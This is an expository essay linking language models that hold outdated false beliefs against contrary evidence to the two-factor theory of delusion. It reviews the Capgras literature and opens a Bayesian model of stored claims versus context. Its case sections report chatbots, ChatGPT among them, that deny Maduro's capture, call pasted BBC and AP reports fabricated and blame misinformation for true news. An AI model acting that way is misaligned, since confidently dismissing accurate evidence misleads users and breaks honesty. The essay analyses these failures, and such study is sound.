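# Evidence-resistant false beliefs in language models and the two-factor account of delusion

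## What it means for a language model to hold a false belief against evidence

An evidence-resistant false belief in a language model is a false claim that the model keeps making after it has been given good evidence against it. In a typical case, a country's government has fallen in the year or two since a chatbot's training text was written, and the chatbot dismisses news reports of the fall that a user pastes into the conversation. Psychiatrists have long studied fixed false beliefs in people, and one theory from this work, the two-factor account of delusion, attributes them to two faults. One brings the false idea to mind, and the other stops the person from rejecting it. The theory also suggests a way to study chatbots, since a model must first produce the false claim and then fail to drop it.

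### Weights and context

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of text, using an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in the program, called weights, until the predictions are good. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and whatever the model has learned about the world is spread across them. If someone asks a model for the capital of France and provides no other text, the answer "Paris" comes from the weights alone. A stored claim is one that a model can produce in this way, with no supporting text in the prompt.

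The other source of an answer is the context, all the text the model reads when it answers. This includes the user's question and usually much more, such as the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents and search results. Each prediction depends on both the weights and the context. If a user pastes in an annual report and asks for last year's revenue, the model takes the figure from the context but needs its weights to read the report. The two sources usually agree or concern different things. When the context contradicts a claim stored in the weights, the contradiction is called a knowledge conflict.

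Some of a model's stored claims are false because the training text was wrong. Others were true when they were written but have since become outdated. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives cutoffs of August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5*, gives a release date of 9 June 2026 for that model, so its training data were already about five months old at release. Anthropic promises to keep it running until June 2027 at the earliest, when the gap will be nearly a year and a half. The lag is shorter for newer models, but it remains. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four of the company's latest models. The weights also don't record how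 much time has passed since training, so a model can learn today's date only from its context.

Companies deal with this mainly by letting the chatbot search the web, which puts fresh text into the context. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much that helps in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News stories. On the US and Canadian questions, accuracy was 89 to 97 per cent with search on and 51 to 61 per cent with search off. Blind guessing would give 20 per cent, so the weights evidently support some decent guesses about events after the cutoff, but the answers are much less accurate than those given with search.

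### Belief, and a working definition

Here, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim and relies on it across differently worded questions and tasks. This definition implies nothing about whether the model is conscious. A single output is weak evidence of belief because answers vary with phrasing and partly by chance, and a model writing a novel may assert claims it does not rely on elsewhere. To test whether a model believes that Nicolás Maduro governs Venezuela, one could ask it directly, ask who would sign a treaty on Venezuela's behalf, and ask for a briefing on the region, then check whether the same claim appears each time.

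Developers already describe language models as having beliefs. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports its models' results on MASK, a public test of whether a model will state something it believes to be false when pressed to by a user or its instructions. Such a test makes sense only if a model's assertions under pressure can differ from those it makes otherwise, and using it doesn't require a view about inner experience.

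With that in hand, a model holds an evidence-resistant false belief when four conditions are met:

- The claim is false at the time the model answers.
- Evidence against the claim is in the context.
- The evidence is good enough that a careful reader would revise the claim.
- The model still asserts the claim, or relies on it.

The careful reader has the same background knowledge as the model, sees the same text and knows that this knowledge stops at some past date. A model that goes from "this did not happen" to "I can't tell whether this happened" has revised its belief, even though it hasn't fully reversed it, and so does not have the fault.

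Requiring evidence in the context rules out plain ignorance. A model whose training data end in 2024 will probably name Maduro if it is asked in 2026 who leads Venezuela and given nothing else to read. Its answer is out of date, and perhaps too confident, but the model has not resisted any evidence. Anthropic's closed-book test of factual questions on 41 subjects marks each answer right, wrong or declined, which separates a model that admits ignorance from one that invents an answer. Neither model is resisting evidence, because the test supplies none.

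A one-off slip can look more like a false belief held against evidence, because the evidence may be in the context. Suzgun and colleagues saw chatbots state the correct fact in their written reasoning and then pick the letter of a different option. Such an answer is false and goes against the evidence, but it does not reflect a belief, because the model does not rely on the false claim anywhere else and would probably answer correctly if the question were reworded.

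Justified distrust is harder to separate from a false belief held against evidence, because the difference depends on how good the evidence is. After US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, plenty of bad evidence circulated for an event that had really happened. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that viral pictures of him under guard at an airfield were forgeries, some with the watermark of Google's AI tools, although the White House had confirmed the capture itself. The German broadcaster DW traced a video circulating at the time to a protest after Venezuela's 2024 election. A model shown one of those pictures would be right to doubt the picture but would have no reason to deny the capture, since people forge pictures of real events too.

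A user's unsupported claim is also weak evidence, and a model that always accepted such claims would do badly. Suzgun and colleagues rewrote news questions so that each contained one false detail, such as a figure credited to the wrong organisation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro accepted the false detail 20 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted it 64 per cent of the time. Trusting users too much leads to the opposite failure, over-acceptance, in which a model gives up a true claim for a false one in the context.

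Even weak evidence can give reason to doubt a claim that was likely to become outdated. *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out*, a post by the blogger abewontbesilent, describes an argument in April 2026 in which ChatGPT insisted that Eric Adams was still mayor of New York, although Zohran Mamdani had taken office on 1 January. The blogger offered little beyond repeated assertion, so this is a marginal case under the definition. But Adams's term was scheduled to end on the last day of 2025, and a careful reader who knew this would have stopped insisting and checked.

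### The Maduro test of 3 January 2026

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search service, said credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake, according to *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Barrett had consulted about the failures. Marcus pointed out that accurate reports were already online when Barrett asked.

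WIRED regarded the wrong answers as expected behaviour. The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its stored claim about Venezuela was more than a year old.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). Its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so the weights were presumably the same and still contained the stored claim. The context had changed because it now included search results.

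Chatbots with search do not search for every question, because searching is slow and costs money. CJR explains that an automated routing system decides whether to search or to answer from the weights alone, based on the wording of the question and the surrounding conversation. The companies do not disclose how the routing works, and sometimes it goes wrong. A spokesperson for Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged Barrett's question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it. Marcus has another explanation for ChatGPT's quick recovery. When he experimented briefly a couple of hours after the failure, OpenAI seemed to have patched the problem already. The two explanations are compatible, since a patch might have made ChatGPT search when the topic came up, and neither requires a change to the weights.

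ChatGPT's denial meets two of the four conditions in the definition above, because the claim was false and the model asserted it. But as far as the published accounts show, the only evidence in the context was a question that assumed the capture had happened, which is very weak evidence. ChatGPT had failed to look for more, so the case does not show what it would have done with stronger evidence in its context. Failing to look is still a serious fault in a product sold as current (CJR calls it a "product defect"), and the confident tone made it worse, because both chatbots blamed misinformation for a report that was true.

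The BBC News study gives some idea of how common the two failures are in ordinary use. Suzgun and colleagues sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8 per cent, the chatbot had not found adequate material. In another 32.7 per cent, it answered from a different article on the same subject, with different details. In what they call inference override, the chatbot retrieved the evidence but replaced it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. This accounted for only 123 answers, or 8.2 per cent of the errors and about 1 per cent of all the answers the chatbots gave.

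I would not read that as a general rate, however, and neither should a developer.

Three language models did the sorting, and all three agreed on only about half the cases. More importantly, the questions asked for details of recent stories, such as a figure, a place or the words of a quotation, and a model's weights seldom contain a conflicting claim about such details. Override may be much more common where a model has a firmly stored claim. It also varies between models. Override made up 21.2 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and less than 10 per cent of every other model's, although Gemini 3 Pro was among the most accurate of the six.

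A conversation about the same event, published in April 2026, comes much closer to the definition. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long exchange with ChatGPT that began with a passing mention of Maduro's capture. ChatGPT said that he was still in power. It also relied on this claim when it cited his survival in Caracas as a case study in the limits of American power. The blogger listed news organisations that had reported the capture, and ChatGPT asked for the text of an actual article. When given a BBC report, it called the report fabricated or corrupted, partly because of missing spaces in the byline and a stray "ADVERTISEMENT", both of which are common in text copied from a web page. It then rejected an Associated Press story, an extract from Trump's State of the Union address and finally the whole speech.

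A careful reader might not have changed their mind after the BBC report alone, since anyone can type up a fake article, but by the fourth document ChatGPT's flat denial is hard to defend. Its main argument was that so large an event would have left an unmistakable trail, and that it could see none. But if its training data end before January 2026, its weights would hold no trace of the capture whether or not it happened, so the lack of one was not evidence either way. The evidence ChatGPT said was missing was in the documents it had just dismissed.

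Later that day the blogger brought up news reports about a soldier who had bet on the raid, and told ChatGPT to go ahead with its offer to examine the whole matter. Drawing on material already in the conversation, ChatGPT then concluded, with many qualifications, that Maduro was in US custody. In the same exchange it still denied that Mamdani was mayor. This is one user's account of one product with unknown settings, so it is not evidence of how common such behaviour is. In another reported case, Google's Gemini 3 refused to accept that the year was 2025.

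The difference between the two Maduro cases affects how developers could fix them. More frequent searching would have prevented the failure WIRED found, but it would have done little for the blogger, whose chatbot already had the reports and called them fake. Newer weights would have removed that particular false claim, but the model might still have rejected evidence against the next claim to go out of date. In language models, is the fault that produces a false claim separate from the fault that lets it persist despite the evidence? If so, can developers fix one without fixing the other?

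## The two-factor account of delusion and its rivals

Neuropsychologists have asked a similar question about people, and much of their answer comes from Capgras delusion, a rare condition in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. The patient agrees that the supposed impostor looks just like the missing person. The patient keeps the belief even when the spouse protests and friends and doctors insist that it is false. The rest of the patient's thinking often seems normal.

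*Delusional Belief* (Coltheart, Langdon and McKay, 2011) treats delusions as beliefs. It is fair to question whether these patients really believe what they say, since they don't usually look for the missing spouse, but the paper argues that what people do depends on their motives as well as their beliefs, and that these patients have disturbed emotions. Some may also realise that acting on the belief could put them in hospital.

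The two-factor account concerns monothematic delusions, in which all of the patient's delusional beliefs share a single theme. It explains much less about delusions that span many themes, like those of Daniel Schreber, a German judge who believed both that his brain was softening and that divine forces were preparing him for a union with God. For a monothematic delusion, the first factor explains what brought the idea to mind, and the second explains why the patient accepted it despite so much evidence against it.

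### A familiar face without the usual response

People sweat slightly more when they see a face they know, and electrodes can measure this as a skin conductance response. Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested in 1990 that Capgras delusion comes from damage to the system behind this response. If so, patients should recognise familiar faces but show no larger response to them than to strangers' faces.

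Ellis, Young and colleagues (1997), in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, tested this by comparing five Capgras patients with five middle-aged members of the public and five psychiatric patients taking similar drugs. Both comparison groups sweated more in response to famous faces than to unknown ones. The Capgras patients did not, even though they recognised every famous face in the experiment. Their sweating response to sounds was normal, which suggests that the damage lay in the connection between face recognition and that response.

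Five patients is a small group, but William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran obtained the same result in 1997. Ten years later an Italian team found it with the faces of a patient's own family, the people the delusion was about. The content of the delusion also seems to match the missing response closely. *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices* (Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues, 2001) describes a voice-specific form of the delusion in which familiar faces produced the response but familiar voices did not.

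Coltheart and his co-authors use the American philosopher C. S. Peirce's notion of abduction to explain how a missing bodily response leads to the idea that one's wife is an impostor. In abduction, someone notices a surprising fact, sees that it would be expected if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. A man sees a woman who looks exactly like his wife, but his body does not respond as it does to his wife. That is what would happen if she were a stranger. The inference is legitimate in Peirce's sense even though its conclusion is bizarre, because abduction only produces candidates for belief. A separate process has to weigh each candidate against everything else the person knows.

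If the missing response were enough to cause the delusion, everyone without it would have the delusion. Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1995), in *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, studied four patients with damage on both sides of the brain to the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Like Capgras patients, they recognised familiar faces but did not respond to them more than to unfamiliar ones. But as Coltheart and colleagues point out, none of them thought that their relatives were impostors. Coltheart and his co-authors still think the missing response plays a part in Capgras delusion, because it fits the content of the delusion so well, and they infer that Capgras patients also have a fault in evaluating beliefs.

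The title of the 1995 paper could mislead here. A double dissociation is a pair of cases, each showing one of two faults without the other, which researchers take as evidence that the faults are separate. Tranel and his co-authors had such a pair. Damage further back in the brain can abolish face recognition but spare the skin response, and frontal damage can do the reverse. This separates recognising a face from responding to it, but does not bear on evaluation. The case for a second factor rests on a single dissociation, in which some people with the first factor have a delusion and others do not.

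### The same method for other delusions

Coltheart and his co-authors turn the reasoning about Capgras into a method for any monothematic delusion:

1. Find or propose a fault that would give the patient some abnormal experience or other abnormal data.
2. Show that the delusional idea, if true, would lead one to expect those data.
3. Find people who have the same fault but no delusion.
4. Look for damage to the right lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the right frontal lobe, in the patient with the delusion.

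The third step justifies positing a second factor. The first factor should differ between delusions because it supplies their content, but the second should be the same in all of them.

| Delusion | Proposed first factor | People with a similar fault and no delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Frégoli: people I know are following me in disguise | The body responds strongly even to strangers' faces | A patient who found strangers' faces highly familiar |
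| Cotard: I am dead | The body barely responds to anything | Patients with pure autonomic failure |
| Mirrored-self misidentification: the person in the mirror is someone else | Poor face perception, or lost understanding of mirrors | Other patients with either problem |
| Alien control: someone else moves my body | Expected and actual feedback from movements fail to match | A patient who gets no sensory feedback from movement |
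| Somatoparaphrenia: this arm is not mine | Paralysis of the left arm | Many patients with left-sided paralysis |

The support is uneven. Many people with a paralysed arm know that the arm is theirs, so the contrast in the last row is well supported. Coltheart and his co-authors admit that the Frégoli and Cotard accounts are largely speculative, but they specify results that would refute them. For example, the Cotard account would be wrong if patients turned out to have normal skin responses to arousing stimuli.

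The two-factor account has to explain anosognosia differently. Some patients with a paralysed arm insist that they can move it. This is an ordinary belief that was true until the stroke, and they have failed to give it up. Coltheart and his co-authors suggest that the first factor here is a loss of sensation or something similar, which keeps the patient from noticing that the arm has not moved. The loss removes an experience that would have displaced the old belief, rather than introducing a new idea. The patient can still see the arm lying there when a doctor asks them to move it, so the second factor has to explain why they keep the belief anyway. A language model that makes an outdated claim looks more like this patient than like someone with Capgras delusion.

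### A Bayesian version

In 2010 Coltheart, with the philosophers Peter Menzies and John Sutton, gave the account a mathematical form using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. Ryan McKay, a psychologist and also a two-factor theorist, then criticized their model in detail. He gives the following example in *Delusional Inference*.

A man has a small stroke on his way home, and it cuts the link between face recognition and his bodily response to faces. At home he meets a woman who looks like his wife and claims to be his wife. There are two hypotheses, that she is a stranger and that she is his wife. The first data, which the model labels *o*, are that her face looks familiar but his body does not respond to it. Bayes' theorem then gives:

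P(stranger | *o*) / P(wife | *o*) = [P(stranger) / P(wife)] × [P(*o* | stranger) / P(*o* | wife)]

The left-hand side is the odds that she is a stranger after he has met her. The first bracket is the prior odds, which are the odds he gave that hypothesis before the new evidence. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if she is a stranger than if she is his wife.

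Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton put the prior probability that the woman is a stranger at 0.01 and that she is the man's wife at 0.99, so the prior odds are 99 to 1 against her being a stranger. They put the probability of *o* at 0.999 if she is a stranger and 0.001 if she is his wife, a likelihood ratio of 999. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 10 to 1 that she is a stranger, or a probability of 0.91. On these figures, a man who reasons perfectly will conclude that his wife is a stranger.

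Later he meets further data, *o\**. His friends and family accept the woman, her ring has his wife's initials inside it, and she knows things about his past that only his wife could know. All this is far more probable if she is his wife. The odds stand at about 10 to 1 for a stranger, so the wife hypothesis becomes the more probable one if *o\** is more than ten times as probable under it as under the stranger hypothesis. In the 2010 account, the patients with frontal damage briefly took their spouses for strangers and then corrected themselves in this way. Capgras patients have a second factor that prevents them from using *o\** to revise the belief. Their reasoning in forming the delusion was sound, and the only fault is their failure to revise it.

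### McKay's objections and his alternative

McKay thinks a prior of 0.01 is absurdly high. A man with that prior who saw his wife once a day would expect an impostor more than three times a year. McKay instead tries 0.00027, or about one impostor every ten years, which is still generous. With the same likelihoods, the probability that the woman is a stranger given *o* is only 0.21, so the man would still conclude that she is his wife. Coltheart and his colleagues could answer that a missing response to one's own wife is even stronger evidence than they had assumed, but their conclusion would then depend on a likelihood that nobody has measured.

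There is also no evidence that the frontal patients ever thought their relatives were strangers, as the 2010 paper concedes. McKay adds that *o* is still present when *o\** arrives. The man's body still fails to respond to his wife while his friends are vouching for her, so any hypothesis must account for both. If *o* was strong enough to outweigh his wife's testimony, it might outweigh his friends' testimony too. This objection seems weaker to me, because separate pieces of evidence add up, and ten-to-one odds are not hard to overturn with an engraved ring and a shared past.

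The timing is harder to defend. Someone who could not revise beliefs on new evidence could not have reacted to *o*. So the stroke would have to cause the first fault, the man would have to form his belief, and then the second fault would have to occur before anyone could argue with him. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* repeats and endorses this objection. McKay also notes that such a patient should be unable to accept that the government, or even the weather, had changed, and he knows of no evidence that patients with delusions are so rigid.

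McKay's own proposal, which builds on work by Tony Stone and Andrew Young, is nearly the reverse. Sensible people balance keeping their existing beliefs against explaining what they observe. McKay suggests that patients with delusions give too much weight to explanation, and so too little to how improbable a hypothesis was to begin with.

The model has one adjustable number, *x*, between −1 and +1. At zero the person follows Bayes' theorem. When *x* is positive, each prior moves that fraction of the way towards an even split between the hypotheses. With *n* hypotheses, the adjusted prior is P(h) − *x* × [P(h) − 1/*n*]. When *x* is negative, the likelihoods move towards an even split instead, so evidence counts for less and the person clings to existing beliefs. A very small positive bias is enough to produce the delusion:

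| | 2010 model | Rarer impostors, no bias | Rarer impostors, *x* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a stranger | 0.01 | 0.00027 | 0.00027 |
| Prior after the bias | 0.01 | 0.00027 | 0.0103 |
| Probability of *o* if she is a stranger | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Probability of *o* if she is his wife | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Probability of a stranger after *o* | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

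The bias raises the prior from 0.00027 to about 0.0103, almost exactly the figure McKay had rejected as unrealistic. The calculations in the two models are therefore nearly identical, but in the 2010 model a healthy man expects impostors that often, while in McKay's model the higher prior results from a fault. The frontal patients lack that fault, so they never form the delusion. The two faults can arise in either order.

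McKay's model explains the onset of the delusion better than its persistence. Suppose the patient now hears testimony *o\** that is a hundred times more probable if the woman is his wife than if she is a stranger. With the same bias, the same formula lowers the probability that she is a stranger from 0.91 to about 0.09. A patient who too readily accepts whatever explains the evidence should also be persuaded by good evidence against the delusion. McKay can reply that the missing response outweighs the testimony, but then the first factor alone has to explain why the delusion persists.

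*How unexpected observations lead to new beliefs*, which Coltheart later wrote with the philosopher Martin Davies, develops Peirce's idea of abduction into an eight-step model of how a surprising observation leads to a new belief. *Failure of hypothesis evaluation as a factor in delusional belief* (Coltheart and Davies, 2021) places the fault at step seven, where a person checks a hypothesis's predictions against the relevant evidence. If a spouse were really a stranger, for instance, they would not be expected to know where the couple spent their honeymoon. On this account, the second factor is a failure to reject a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it.

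This proposal stays close to the 2010 account and seems to ease the problem of timing. A patient who cannot carry out step seven might still notice something odd and think of an explanation for it, so both faults could be present from the start. The proposal also makes the second factor a fault in handling contrary evidence, which is quite different from McKay's version of the second factor, a readiness to accept a good explanation.

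### Why only one delusion?

Odd ideas occur to everyone, so a patient whose evaluation of beliefs is generally faulty should end up with many odd beliefs, but people with monothematic delusions don't. *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* treats this as a general weakness of two-factor theories, since a reasoning bias should affect beliefs on every subject and several of these patients are strikingly normal outside their delusion.

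Coltheart, Langdon and McKay answer that the evaluation system is weakened but not destroyed. It can still reject an odd idea that occurs once, but the Capgras idea recurs every time the patient sees his wife, and only a fully working system could keep rejecting it.

Coltheart and his co-authors draw part of their evidence from patients who disown a paralysed left arm. When doctors run cold water into such a patient's left ear, the delusion can disappear for some hours before it returns. The water activates the right half of the brain, including part of the prefrontal cortex. The researchers infer that the patient's evaluation system still exists, because stimulation could not improve a system that was gone. This evidence is suggestive, but the water activates more than the prefrontal cortex. It might instead have restored some sense of owning the arm, which would be a change in the first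 factor.

A weakened evaluation system would also explain why some delusions come and go. If relatives argue with the patient and present enough good evidence, the patient may give up the delusion. When they stop arguing, the abnormal experience continues and the delusion returns. Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patient and therapist examine evidence for other explanations together, can work for the same reason. For delusions on many unrelated themes, the authors offer only conjectures, including several first factors at once or a much more severely damaged evaluation system.

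The appeal to repetition has a gap, though. A man who has learned that his body does not respond to his wife's face should expect the same tomorrow, whether or not the woman he sees is his wife, so each new failure gives him very little new evidence. If repetition weakens his resistance, he must be counting the same evidence repeatedly, and the account needs to include a reason for this. McKay's model has a more serious problem. With a bias of 0.02 and two hypotheses, a person will accept any explanation that fits the data more than about 99 times better than its rival, however improbable it was beforehand. Such a person should develop delusions quickly unless data that favor one explanation this strongly are very rare.

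### One factor or two?

The simplest alternative is to deny that patients reason abnormally. The American psychologist Brendan Maher held that a delusion is a normal attempt to explain an abnormal experience. The standard objection to his view is that the frontal patients seem to have the experience without the delusion.

Ema Sullivan-Bissett and Paul Noordhof, philosophers who defend a version of Maher's theory, reply that they never claimed the experience was sufficient for delusion. They hold that an abnormal experience leads to delusion in only some people because people differ in background and habits of thought, and that these differences can all be within the normal range. In *Unimpaired abduction to alien abduction*, Sullivan-Bissett argues that we can explain why some people believe aliens have abducted them without supposing any abnormality in how they form or evaluate beliefs,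 and that we can explain monothematic delusions the same way.

Two-factor theorists have discussed the same people. Richard McNally and Susan Clancy studied ten of them in 2005. All ten had woken up paralysed, had strange sensations, heard strange sounds, and felt that other creatures were in the room. These are symptoms of sleep paralysis, which is quite common. Most people who have it don't conclude that aliens took them, but these ten did, and they also held a range of New Age beliefs. Coltheart and colleagues are willing to call those background beliefs a second factor, even though they involve no brain damage. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof regard them as ordinary variation between people.

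The two sides disagree partly about the meaning of "factor". Both accept that something besides the experience determines who develops the delusion, but they disagree about whether it has to be abnormal. They are closer than their labels suggest on the separate question of whether the experience and this other contribution can vary independently.

In 2023 the philosopher Chenwei Nie criticised Maher's theory. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof answered in 2024 by comparing delusions with beliefs in conspiracy theories, which they find irrational but easy to understand. In *One-Factor versus Two-Factor Theory of Delusion* (2025), Nie replies that everyday irrational beliefs, such as a mother's belief that her son is innocent when she knows all the evidence against him, can be just as puzzling as delusions.

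Nie then notes that skin conductance studies support the two-factor theorists' version of the abnormal experience. He finds no neuropsychological evidence for the more "profound" experience that Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof need, one strong enough to lead a normal reasoner to the delusion. Researchers have also found that several candidates for the second factor correlate with delusions, whereas nobody has shown this for the one-factor theory's normal style of explanation. Nie accepts that correlation does not establish causation. This limits the evidence, since a reasoning problem could be a result of the delusion or of the same brain damage. He also says he is not defending the two-factor theory in particular, and thinks there may be more than one missing factor.

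### Prediction error and the four frontal patients

A different one-factor theory comes from research on learning. A prediction error is the gap between what the brain expected and what happened, and such errors prompt people to revise their beliefs. If the brain signals errors when nothing surprising has happened, trivial events will seem to need explaining, and delusions may follow. Parrott (2019) notes in *Delusional predictions and explanations* that these theories keep Maher's idea that delusions explain something strange, but the person need not be conscious of it.

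Phil Corlett, a psychiatry researcher at Yale, and his colleagues supported the theory with brain scans in 2007. Volunteers learned which foods gave an imaginary person an allergic reaction, then saw results that fitted or broke the pattern. In healthy people, part of the right prefrontal cortex responded more when the pattern broke. In patients with delusions, it responded about equally to both, and the two responses differed least in the patients with the most severe delusions.

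For a time Corlett saw little conflict with the two-factor account. Corlett, Honey and Fletcher (2016), in *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis*, called the argument for two factors "compelling" and suggested that the theories described different levels of the same thing. Then Corlett came across a 1994 paper by Tranel and Hanna Damasio with fuller details of the four frontal patients, who were supposed to have only the first factor. According to Corlett (2019), these patients lacked skin responses to almost every kind of emotionally striking picture, as well as to familiar faces. If he is right, they had a broader version of the first factor. He also says that some of them had damage to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the region that two-factor theorists had begun to connect with the second factor.

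McKay, in *Measles, Magic and Misidentifications*, replied that two-factor theorists had known about the broader deficit since 2000 and had therefore turned to other cases as well. He agreed that two of the four patients had right dorsolateral damage, but argued that the region is large and damage to it might miss the circuits that matter. Most two-factor theorists had in any case referred more loosely to the right frontal lobe or the right hemisphere.

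Corlett accepted some of this but reasonably asked why, if everyone had known for 19 years that these patients were a poor comparison, people still built the argument on them. His two criticisms partly undercut each other, because if the four patients never had the right first factor, nobody would expect them to have Capgras delusion, whether or not their evaluation system was damaged. But defending the proposed location of the second factor in this way means giving up the best-known reason for believing that a second factor exists. The two-factor account then has to rely on its other contrasts, such as the many people with a paralysed arm who know it is their own.

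Corlett also complained that nobody had tested the account's predictions for Frégoli and Cotard delusion. For both, the 2011 paper had named people with similar faults and no delusion, as the table above shows, but it described the faults proposed in the patients with delusions as largely guesswork.

Corlett also questions whether the two factors are separate. If beliefs can alter perception, as some experiments suggest, a single fault in belief might produce both the strange experience and the failure to reject the idea. He also wanted a double dissociation, with a Capgras patient whose perception was normal. Nie (2019), in *Continuing commentary*, points out that such a patient would refute the two-factor theory, because the delusion would then need only one fault. A proper double dissociation would pair someone who has faulty perception and sound evaluation with someone who has normal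 perception and faulty evaluation, and the second person need not have any delusion. Nie argues that the theory does not require even this dissociation, because both faults could be necessary even if they always occurred together or one contributed to the other.

That protects the theory but makes it somewhat less useful in practice, because two faults that always occur together, or that reinforce each other, would be much harder to treat separately.

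Several authors have tried to combine the theories. McKay suggested in *Delusional Inference* that the first factor produces a prediction error and the second amplifies it. On that view, either factor might cause a delusion by itself if strong enough, which contradicts the usual claim that both are necessary. In *Explaining delusional beliefs* (2019), Kengo Miyazono and McKay propose a hybrid in which one of the factors concerns the precision that the brain assigns to an abnormal prediction error. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* also argues that the two approaches can be integrated. Corlett doubts this. He asks which factor he is measuring when he scans patients for prediction errors, and he has received no agreed answer.

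### The brain evidence and the state of the second factor

In 2017 the neurologist Ryan Darby and his colleagues studied the brain damage behind delusions of misidentification. The damage was in different places in different patients, so they examined which regions each damaged area is normally connected to. According to *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy*, the damaged areas were connected to an area near the back of the brain that is active when people find something familiar, and to a right frontal area that is active when events violate expectations. McKay considers this strong independent support for two factors. The posterior cortical atrophy study followed one patient with a progressive brain disease and identified a similar pair of regions, though some of the patient's right hemisphere had already shrunk by then.

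Darby himself criticized the two-factor theory in 2019, arguing that complex mental processes depend on networks spread across the brain and that the theory ties them too closely to single regions. Nie answers that Coltheart and his colleagues had already described belief evaluation as a circuit involving several regions. The network view has since become common. *When images come to life* (2026), a report on four patients with dementia who believed that people in pictures were alive, attributes misidentification to disrupted networks rather than to damage in one place. This is compatible with two factors, but it also means that one injury can disturb both networks, even if their functions are distinct.

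The most direct test of the frontal region used healthy volunteers. Hypnotic suggestion can produce temporary imitations of many delusions, and two-factor theorists think it does this by interfering with belief evaluation. Coltheart, Cox and colleagues (2018), in *Belief, delusion, hypnosis, and the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, therefore disrupted that region with repeated magnetic pulses through the skull and measured how well people responded to hypnosis. Pulses on the left side had no effect on any measure. In a second experiment, pulses on the right side made people more hypnotisable on an objective measure, as the theory had predicted.

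The result supports the theory, but only on the assumption that accepting a hypnotist's suggestion is like accepting a delusion. A volunteer who willingly goes along with a suggestion for a few minutes is very different from a patient who has resisted all contrary evidence. Separate experiments also tested the left and right sides, so the contrast between them is less secure than it would be from a direct comparison.

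Researchers still disagree about what the second factor is. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, though written partly by a defender of the one-factor view, describes the two-factor approach as probably the orthodoxy, and sorts the proposals into biases, deficits and errors of performance. One early candidate was a tendency to jump to conclusions. In a 1988 experiment, people saw beads drawn from a hidden jar and had to decide whether it held 85 red beads and 15 yellow ones or the reverse. Nearly half of the participants with delusions decided after a single bead. But if both jars are equally likely at the start, one red bead makes the mostly red jar 85 per cent probable, so a quick decision is not obviously bad reasoning. Many two-factor theorists gave up this candidate more than a decade ago. The main candidates now are poor working memory or executive control, and a bias against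 contrary evidence.

The claim that an abnormal experience is not enough by itself to cause a delusion is well supported, and even one-factor theorists accept it in their own way. There is much weaker support for the idea that the second factor is one general fault in evaluating evidence. That support comes from small groups of patients, associations and indirect experiments, and the most famous comparison group has turned out to be a poor match. Corlett has offered to run a joint study with two-factor theorists, with predictions published in advance. It would give his learning tasks to Capgras patients, people with other psychotic illnesses and healthy volunteers.

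The evidence that the two faults can occur separately is weaker still. Many people have something like the first factor without a delusion. Clear cases of the second factor alone are much harder to find, partly because a person who evaluates beliefs badly but has had no strange experience might never see a doctor. The volunteers in the magnetic stimulation study may be the closest cases, and their condition was temporary. Researchers cannot give people a lasting fault in evaluation, but they can try this with a language model by training a false claim into it and separately changing how it treats evidence in its context.

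## Applying the two factors to language models

In a language model, the first factor is a false stored claim, and the second is that contrary text in the context fails to change the answer. A model with only the first fault gives an outdated answer but drops it when a user supplies good evidence, whereas a model with both faults keeps it. A model with only the second fault might seem to work well for a long time, because ignoring the context does little visible harm while the stored claims are true.

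No published work seems to apply the two-factor account directly to language models. Several papers use the word "delusion" for faults in AI systems, but they mean quite different things by it. Some of them also borrow the idea that separate systems form and evaluate beliefs.

### Prior odds and the use of evidence

The formula adapts the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds / (likelihood ratio)^a

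The odds are the probability of the false stored claim divided by the probability of its true rival. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the rival is true than if the stored claim is true, so a large ratio counts against the stored claim. The exponent *a* measures how much of the evidence the model uses, from none at *a* = 0 to all of it at *a* = 1. A value below 1 represents the second factor.

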